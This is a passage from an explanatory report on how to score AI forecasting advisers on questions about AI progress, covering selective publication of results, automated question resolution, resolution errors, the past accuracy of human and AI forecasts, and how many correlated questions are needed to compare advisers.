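Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* is about a test of research and engineering problems that OpenAI itself grades. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous. This rule distorts the record if companies prefer to publish good news.

Suppose OpenAI's best model has an even chance of getting more than half the problems right, and that OpenAI publishes 90% of results above half and 40% of those below. The chance of a published success is 45% and the chance of a published failure is 20%, so 69% of the questions that get an answer resolve "yes". An adviser that correctly said 50% would look badly underconfident. If an unpublished result counted as "no", the right forecast would be 45%. Either way, the adviser has to predict what the company will disclose as well as what its model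 can do.

People can also underestimate how much developers will disclose. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected developers not to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why their forecasts were too low. If the adviser is an OpenAI model, OpenAI can decide which of the adviser's forecasts get scored by choosing what to disclose.

This problem is worse for incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are best placed to record AI failures but have a strong reason not to, because plaintiffs could use the records in court. The EU's AI Act and California's law require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical cases. A question about the number of public incidents can be easy to resolve even if that number is a poor measure of how often AI systems cause harm.

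### Letting AI write and settle the questions

Writing careful questions takes a lot of human time, which limits how many an adviser can answer. The forecasting company FutureSearch tried using AI agents that search the web to write them instead. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. One agent proposed questions from each text, another added precise criteria, and others rejected questions that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle. Of 14,073 draft questions, 1,499 passed, and these resolved between mid-October and the end of 2025.

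Three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro then looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided. A human expert spent about 13 minutes checking each of 100 randomly chosen questions and found that three should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% of the questions were sound. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its own questions. But outside forecasters who read 149 of the new questions beforehand rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so the 96% estimate may be slightly too high.

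The expert also found four wrong resolutions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Two were wrong yes-or-no answers and two were questions the system should have annulled. The agents had most trouble with obscure events that might not have happened, since finding nothing on Google is only weak evidence that an event didn't occur, and with pages that require clicking or filling in a form.

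That second weakness matters for AI questions because settling one can take several steps. For the data-centre question above, someone has to change the settings on Epoch's chart, download a file and read the right column. FutureSearch's set covered 12 topics, but not AI development, which Bosse and colleagues leave for future work, so their 95% accuracy may not hold for AI questions.

### What a 5% error does to the scores

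A few wrong resolutions hardly affect forecasts near 50%, but they can swamp forecasts near certainty. Suppose an event has probability *p*, the adviser honestly says *p*, and the record shows the opposite of the true outcome with probability *e*. When the record is right, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). When it is wrong, the expected score is *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. The difference between the two is (1 − 2*p*)², so errors add *e*(1 − 2*p*)² to the expected score. With *e* at 5%:

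| Honest forecast | Brier, no errors | Brier, 5% errors | Log, no errors | Log, 5% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 | −0.611 | −0.628 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 | −0.325 | −0.413 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 | −0.056 | −0.281 |

At 99%, mistakes in the record make the expected Brier score almost six times as bad and account for nearly all of it. They can also reverse the ranking of two advisers. If events really have a 99% chance, an adviser that forecasts 90% should score 0.018 and lose to one that forecasts 99%. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the adviser that forecasts 90% should score 0.057 and narrowly win. It wins clearly on the log score, −0.235 to −0.281.

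This overstates the damage in FutureSearch's case, because only two of the four errors were reversed answers. At a 2% reversal rate, the adviser that says 99% is still ahead on the Brier score, and it falls behind only at about 4.6%. But many AI questions are near-certain by the time they close. For example, the crowd's last forecast on RAND's question about federal AI legislation was 1%. A sensible precaution is for a person to check every question on which any adviser was very confident and apparently wrong. At 13 minutes each, this takes far less time than checking every question.

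### What resolves fast and what strategy needs

Most of the available questions aren't ones a strategist would choose, even if they resolve perfectly. Sempere complained in 2023 that AI forecasting questions had little connection to decisions, and gave examples from a Metaculus tournament, such as the number of language-processing papers over a decade and the price-performance of graphics chips. Asking whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed would be more useful, but Sempere admits that such questions may be worse for forecasting. The important concepts are also vague. One of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI. A question about whether AI will permanently disempower humanity would resolve too late to be useful.

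One partial remedy is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combine them into an index. *Long list of AI questions* suggests another, a "resolution council" that would use its own judgment to resolve questions no dashboard can settle. This would allow many more questions to be scored, but an adviser could then score well by predicting the council's opinions, and the council may be wrong about the same things as the adviser.

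The mismatch was still easy to see in June 2026. A few AI questions on Metaculus were about benchmark scores at the end of that summer. Others were about whether governments would nationalize AI companies before 2030, or what kind of group would develop the first transformative AI.

The Metaculus question *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* came closer to what a strategist needs. It asked 15 forecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive if three AI labs held back their systems' capabilities, and when it would arrive if they didn't. Their forecasts were May 2030 and April 2028, which suggests that holding back would be associated with a delay of about two years. The labs didn't hold back, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast and will not score it.

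## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Forecasts in one large survey were about right for most 2025 benchmark scores, but those from a panel of experts and superforecasters have been far too low on several measures for 2026. Most of the big errors have been underestimates. There is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI progress, and some of it is easy to misread.

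### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey had problems with OSWorld and RE-Bench, but it is still one of the best records of people's forecasts. AI Digest found the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Epoch AI compared respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column gives the share of those ranges that did.

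| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
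| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in Python software, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Two of the starting levels changed during the survey because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model.

The median forecast on FrontierMath was almost perfect, but this was partly luck, because it fell between two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. It was only slightly more accurate than assuming that o3's score would stand all year, which would have been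 9 points too low. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores.

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% respondents aimed for. (The OSWorld figure may use the uncorrected score of 66.3%.) But little more than a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

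They did much worse on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion, and it then grew 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The respondents also did poorly on OpenAI's risk ratings. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control), and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

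Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions held up, including one that chatbots would write notes to themselves while working on a problem, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. One likely reason, which Epoch AI suggests for its own results, is that benchmarks give forecasters more good data to extrapolate from than other topics do. An adviser whose track record consists mostly of benchmark questions could therefore look more accurate than it would be on questions about policy.

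### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to people with stronger credentials. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The second round included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

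*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from experts who get new questions every month, on subjects such as benchmark scores, medicine, hiring at technology companies and data centre capacity. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median hides a wide spread of views. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts predicted far less progress than the leaders of AI companies did.

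Many of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, so most can't be scored yet. But if a model has already beaten a forecast of the highest score by the end of 2026, that forecast was too low.

Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, quickly outpaced expert forecasts. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

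A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a few lucky solutions can look like years of progress. But the question was about the highest score, and a forecaster who knew how small the test was should have allowed for a lucky jump.

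The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later checked his own forecasts and other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these results:

- **FrontierMath.** Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro.** He forecast 23% for the end of 2026, also well above average. He puts the top score at 53% by the end of 2025, which is higher than the institute's 33%.
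- **METR's time horizon.** This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI got there in April. Todd had said six hours, which he thinks is on track.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The total was $100 billion by July.
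- **Use at work.** Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

The panel's FrontierMath forecasts look worse beside those of AI Digest's respondents, who had answered a similar question months earlier. The respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025, while most of the panel later forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026. The respondents were newsletter readers with no better credentials than the panel, but they correctly expected AI to progress quickly.

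Todd's results are also one-sided because he was writing in October. A forecast for 31 December can prove too low by April, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. A review in October will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the errors are balanced in the end. For example, Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but it doesn't count as an error yet. The timing of the review can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, though.

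Some forecasters did expect too much progress. Todd says company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. He also cites *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which found that events have moved at only 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass humans. Revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Three named staff members of AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey, and each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress.

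### AI systems on AI questions

ForecastBench and FutureEval scores don't show how well AI systems forecast AI progress. For instance, the near-tie that Wilson reports for summer 2026 is an average over many subjects. Alexander says the top AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as the top humans have, most strikingly in mathematics.

The largest study with separate results for AI is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, from May 2026. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, of which 1,141 are in AI. A language model turned each paper's abstract into questions about whether the advance would happen by a certain date. The answer is always "yes" for the real advance and "no" for versions with a changed detail, such as a higher benchmark score. A model's score is the average of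 its accuracy on the real claims and on the altered ones, so guessing earns 50%.

On questions about advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%. The other five models scored between 45% and 53%. The paper says this is worse than always answering "no", which would score 57%, but the comparison mixes two scales. The 57% is the share of questions with altered claims. On the averaged score used for the models, always answering "no" gets 50%.

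On questions about AI alone, the six models averaged 49.8% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.4%. These scores include questions about advances from before each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 did no better than a coin toss, even though such questions made up about 71% of all the yes-or-no questions in its test.

This suggests that the test measures something other than foresight. In another experiment the models could search the web with no date limit, so they could find the papers themselves. GPT-5.4 still scored only 60%, because it accepted most of the altered claims along with the real ones. In one case it found the right paper on metal catalysts but overlooked an added condition about particle size. The "no" answers are also doubtful, since they mean only that the original abstract doesn't support the altered claim, and some other paper might support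 it.

The models did better on questions closer to those an adviser would face. They averaged 64% on questions about AI benchmarks, their best result on any AI topic, although there were only about 59 such questions. GPT-5.4 was right 82% of the time when it had to pick which of four approaches had led to an advance in AI.

CUSP also asked the six models when advances would happen, and all six tended to predict dates that were too late. GPT-5.4's predictions were an average of 9.5 months late, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were an average of 12.6 months late. CUSP interprets this as a sign that the models are too conservative. But the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, which alone would make a good forecaster's predictions look late.

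Suppose that each of 100 possible advances is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 24 months. The best guess for a forecaster who knows this is month 12 for all of them. If the tester collects the results after 12 months, about 50 advances will have happened, at month 6 on average, so the forecaster will look six months late despite making no mistake. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its test window was only seven months, ending in March 2026. Any guess after that was bound to count as late, and no guess inside the window could be more than six months early.

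The questions in the study's time capsule avoid this problem because they were still open when the models answered. One has since resolved. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, and the models forecast when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May. All the models had predicted a later date, which fits the charge of conservatism, but this is only one question.

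The study also compared people with GPT-4o, an older model, on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. Many of the advances were already public, and although the organisers told people to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered a result without realising it. None of the six models in the study had a forecasting harness in the main test, and developers have since replaced them all with stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of December 2026 can forecast.

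### Predicting the results of experiments

Two other studies from 2026 tested forecasts of much smaller events, the results of single machine-learning experiments. An adviser on research strategy would need to be able to predict such results, and the forecasts can be checked in hours.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five recent models. They had AI models propose changes to working programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photos, then ran the changed programs to measure the effect. Each of the five models saw the original program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. There were 269 usable results.

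The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down 82% of the time. Its R², the share of the variation in its predictions that the real outcomes account for, was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for the weakest model, Kimi K3. Performance varied a lot by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a good record on one kind of experiment may not carry over even to a similar kind.

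Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates how much a change will matter. For each model, they fitted a line of predicted against actual effects. The slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the others. When a change had a real effect of 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2.

Nobody can foresee everything that will affect an experiment, so good predictions vary less than outcomes do. This result for large effects therefore doesn't show that the predictions were too small. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope of this line equals R². Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 is above its R² of 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, too large.

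To interpret a prediction, a user needs the reverse regression, which estimates the actual effect from the predicted one. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5 the reverse slope is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. When the model predicts an effect of 1 unit, the user should expect about 0.8. The same calculation gives between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models, so all five exaggerate effects.

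In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models which of two research ideas had scored higher on a given benchmark. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A much smaller model reached 77.1% after training on about 10,600 such pairs.

This shows that a little specialised training can help more than general ability, at least on questions of one type. It is weaker evidence about forecasting. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training set and the main test set, but both sets cover the same years. The small model could therefore learn which kinds of method had done better in a period and apply that to other ideas from the same period, an advantage that a forecaster doesn't have. They also tested the model on newer results from other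 fields and report that some of the skill carried over.

### Is AI unusually hard to forecast?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. He says that top forecasters' predictions have been too low every year. He also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

Of the five formal forecasts that Todd counts, three were within the ranges he had given and the other two were much too low. Todd says that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. He often forecast something halfway between. That is a sensible way to handle doubt about a trend, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts were low.

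Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Progress tends to multiply low scores, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who adds two points each time will be badly wrong within a year or so. The pattern can't continue at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. If so, his errors came from a bad method and not from something peculiar to AI.

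The choice of examples makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Anyone who looks up old forecasts of AI's most surprising achievements will find that they were too low, for the same reason that CUSP's dates look late. Starting from bold predictions gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed because AI had not advanced as fast as predicted, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked claims prove very little, but they show that the result depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen.

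Surveys that fix their questions in advance are fairer and give a more moderate picture. Of the seven numerical forecasts in the AI Digest survey, five were too low, one of them by less than a point, and two were too high, a split that could easily be due to chance. An older survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their forecasts had been "just right" overall.

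A sceptic about the anomaly can add that these errors aren't independent. If one change in the trend pushed up benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together, then most of the underestimates reflect the same surprise. If even good forecasters faced one such surprise each year, equally likely to be in either direction, three years in a row would go the same way one time in four.

The argument is weaker for the LEAP forecasts, because the faster trend was already known by late 2025. Forecasters had had a year to adjust when the panel gave its median forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Forecasters who learn from their mistakes shouldn't be able to predict whether their next forecasts will be too high or too low.

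One forecaster's public revisions show how forecasters can learn from new results. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the forecaster lowered the chance of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 then did better than expected. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that alone justified only a small change, since some models are bound to beat expectations. But the next model, Opus 4.6, beat the raised expectations too, and the forecaster made a larger revision.

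## How much evidence do a few hundred scored questions contain?

A few hundred scored questions are usually enough to tell a good adviser from a bad one, but not to tell which of two good advisers is better. Questions about AI progress make this harder because one surprise can settle many of them in the same direction. The developer may also replace the adviser before enough questions have resolved.

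### How many independent questions it takes

Suppose advisers A and B answer the same questions, and the difference on each question is B's Brier score minus A's. The true gap, *δ*, is the average difference over an unlimited supply of questions, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. With *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*.

The usual test counts a gap as real if the average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the advisers are equally good, this happens 5% of the time. For the test to detect a real gap 80% of the time (80% power), the gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in all. Setting *δ* = 2.80 × *s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

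*n* = 7.84 × (*s*/*δ*)².

With a true gap of 0.01 Brier points and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 784 questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for language model tests in general and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. The suggestion rests on an example in which detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions. The example contains a small mistake, using a variance of 1/9 for the differences when its stated assumptions give 1/12. With the correct variance, 727 questions would be enough.

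A gap of 0.01 is bigger than it sounds. If A says *a*, B says *b* and the outcome is *x* (1 or 0), the difference between their scores is

(*b* − *x*)² − (*a* − *x*)² = *b*² − *a*² + 2*x*(*a* − *b*).

Only the last term depends on the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this in *Foresight Arena* to show that, for an event with true probability *q*, the standard deviation is twice the distance between the forecasts times √(*q*(1 − *q*)). At even odds, this equals the distance between the forecasts. Suppose every event is a coin toss, A always forecasts 50%, and B always forecasts either 40% or 60%. The standard deviation is 0.1 and the true gap is 0.01, so it takes 784 questions to tell a perfect forecaster from one that is always ten points off. Questions with lopsided odds are more informative. If the true probability is 90% and B is still ten points off, 282 questions are enough.

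Real forecasts often scatter more than this. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, with no search or background information. Their confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.13 to 0.16 for pairs of Claude models and 0.21 for two sizes of Qwen. The results of Bosse and colleagues imply about 0.10 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which worked from the same web research. A value of 0.1 therefore seems reasonable for advisers that read the same material, and 0.15 is safer for advisers that do their own research.

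| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if *s* = 0.10 | If *s* = 0.15 | If *s* = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | 7,056 | 12,544 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 1,764 | 3,136 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 441 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 71 | 125 |

The top two rows matter most for choosing between leading systems. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006, and no two Claude models that Li and colleagues compared directly were more than 0.009 apart.

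All these figures assume that both advisers answer the same questions, so hard questions worsen both scores. The intervals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 imply that comparing them on separate sets of questions would take about three and a half times as many questions.

In 2023 Nikos Bosse ran a simulation for Metaculus with similar results. A forecaster who always knew the true probability competed against others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster did significantly better less than half of the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time.

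### When one surprise settles many questions

So far each question has brought its own luck. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is *s*²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, is therefore

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 200 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 200/10.95, or about 18. More questions hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20.

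The correlation in this formula is between score differences, so a shared driver reduces the evidence only if the advisers disagree about it. Only the term 2*x*(*a* − *b*) in each score difference depends on the outcome. The score differences on two questions therefore have the same correlation as the outcomes if A's forecast was higher than B's on both questions or lower on both. If A's forecast was higher on one and lower on the other, the correlation changes sign.

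Suppose A expects fast progress and B expects slow progress. A will give higher probabilities on nearly every question about benchmarks, revenue and data centres, and a fast year will make A look better on nearly all of them. Rewording half the questions to ask whether a score will stay below a threshold doesn't help, since that reverses both the outcome and which adviser gave the higher probability. An adviser can also lean one way on purpose, as a gamble. If the advisers' disagreements follow no such pattern, the positive and negative correlations largely cancel, and 200 questions may be worth close to 200 independent ones.

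There is good evidence that benchmark scores have a shared driver. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores and raises scores on every benchmark. A much weaker component separates other models from Claude models, which were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced maths.

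The *r* in the formula should be the correlation between surprises, such as whether an unexpectedly high maths score tends to come with an unexpectedly high coding score. That is probably much lower than the correlations above, so 0.05 is a guess. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart pushes the correlations up, because a newer model beats a much older one at almost everything, which forecasters already expect.

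Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. One is that models have a single underlying ability, in which case a training breakthrough would raise all scores. The other is that developers work on each skill separately but have the money to work on all of them. In that case, a breakthrough in coding might not raise maths scores, but a funding crisis would slow progress in every skill. The weaker Claude component is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at maths.

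In practice, many questions resolve together because they depend on the same model release. Suppose there are 20 releases with ten questions about each, a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same release, and none between questions about different releases. The effective sample size is then 200/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54. The 0.3 is also a guess, but it is close to the correlation in one ordinary test. MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error of a model's score 1.88 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

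Covering more releases is better than asking more questions about each one. Five questions on each of 40 releases would be worth about 91 independent questions. With only 20 releases, no number of questions could be worth more than 67 independent ones. If questions about different releases also have a correlation of just 0.02, because they all depend on the same trend, the original 200 questions are worth only 27 independent ones.

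In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. For example, it had asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, and if the virus spread, many of the answers would be "yes" together. Its formula gives each question in a group of *N* a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so ten related questions count as about 3.1, compared with 2.7 under the cluster formula with a correlation of 0.3. When Metaculus tried the weights on its 2024 tournament, one bot fell from 18th place to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus admits that people can reasonably disagree about the weights, which is a good reason to set them before anyone sees the results.

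The more reliable remedy is to wait and collect questions over several years. At a correlation of 0.05, 800 questions in a single year contain less evidence than 20 independent ones. If the same 800 questions are spread evenly over four years, and the surprises in each year are independent of those in the others, they contain about as much evidence as 73 independent questions.

### Picking the best of many

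A buyer will usually have more than two advisers to choose from. The adviser at the top of a long leaderboard is probably both good and lucky.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestant always knew the true probability, the worst was 30 percentage points off on each question, and the rest were evenly spaced in between. Head to head, a contestant who was 10 points off beat one who was 15 points off 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

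This happens because the best contestants give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, while the weaker ones vary widely. Most of the weaker ones do worse, but among a hundred or more, a few will by luck have erred in the direction events went. When Aldous made even the best contestants 15 points off, the winner was more often one of the better forecasters, but the very best still won less often than most people would guess.

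Aldous points out that the model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real contestants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that AI systems' errors are also correlated. On events from after the Claude models' training data ended, the average correlation between the squared errors of different Claude models was 0.75, and between Claude and Qwen models it was 0.53. A leaderboard of 300 similar systems is therefore less prone to lucky outliers than Aldous's tournament was.

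Ordinary significance tests also produce too many false positives when they compare many contestants. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different 19% of the time, although each test had a 5% false-positive rate. In real data on six models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs looked significantly different, but only three did after correcting for the number of tests.

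The problem gets much worse with hundreds of entrants. Suppose 500 equally skilled advisers each answer 200 independent questions, and the standard deviation is again 0.1. If their luck is independent, the luckiest will typically finish about 0.02 Brier points better than average, which is twice the gap that 784 questions can detect. ForecastBench may contain an example. Dominus counts 90 entries that could plausibly be no better or worse than the market price. Each had a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat it, so luck alone would produce about two apparent winners, which is the number observed.

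Correcting for this takes more questions, but the number grows much more slowly than the number of advisers. A buyer who tests 20 advisers against the current one needs about 1,490 questions instead of 784, and one who tests 500 needs about 2,240. The buyer could instead pick the leader on one set of questions and score it on another, as Metaculus does with its bot team, but would then have to wait for more questions to resolve.

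### When the model behind the record is gone

Waiting is a problem because by the time an adviser has answered several hundred questions about AI, users may have moved to its successor.

Newer models are often better, but this isn't guaranteed, so the old record can't be treated as a minimum. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. This was one of five comparisons, and the difference wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for that. The models also couldn't search. Still, there was no sign of improvement. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, where the bots could read news and shared a prompt, the bot running GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the one running GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't show a decline either.

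One remedy is to keep the old version running. The user can keep relying on the system that has the track record, or give both versions the same questions for a few months and compare their scores. This works only while the developer still offers the old model, unless the user can download it and keep a copy. The drawback of relying on the old version is that it may be a weaker adviser, and its training data about AI gets more out of date every month.

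Bosse and colleagues used a quicker method. In October 2025 they saved the web research for each of their 1,499 questions so that later models could forecast from the same material. They scored Gemini 3 Pro on the whole set, even though it came out near the end of the year. Gemini 3 Pro read what GPT-5 had found, so this tests its judgment but not its ability to search. Each set of questions will also stop being useful once later models have the answers in their training data.

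A developer could instead present a record for the whole model family. The more skill changes between versions, the less a user can learn from that record about the new version. If the typical change is *t* Brier points up or down, then *n* questions answered by the old version are worth *n*/(1 + *nt*²/*s*²) answered by the new one. With *s* at 0.1 and *t* at 0.01, a record of 784 questions is worth about 89, and no record, however long, is worth more than 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.031 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it also had different research to read. If changes of 0.03 are typical, the old record is worth at most 11 questions.

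Pooling results from several periods would add independent surprises, which a record on AI questions lacks most. Raw scores from different periods aren't comparable, but a user can pool each adviser's lead over a common baseline, such as the market price on ForecastBench.

Comparing an adviser with the market can still mislead. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market on questions the market finds hard. Among forecasters who roughly matched or beat the market, scores relative to the market differed by 0.013 between the easiest and hardest groups of questions, which is more than the 0.01 gap a user might be trying to detect. A period with many hard questions could therefore make an adviser look better than it is. In the one comparison Dominus checked, between superforecasters and the market, adjusting for the mix of questions changed the result by only 0.0006.

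### The case that large question sets are enough

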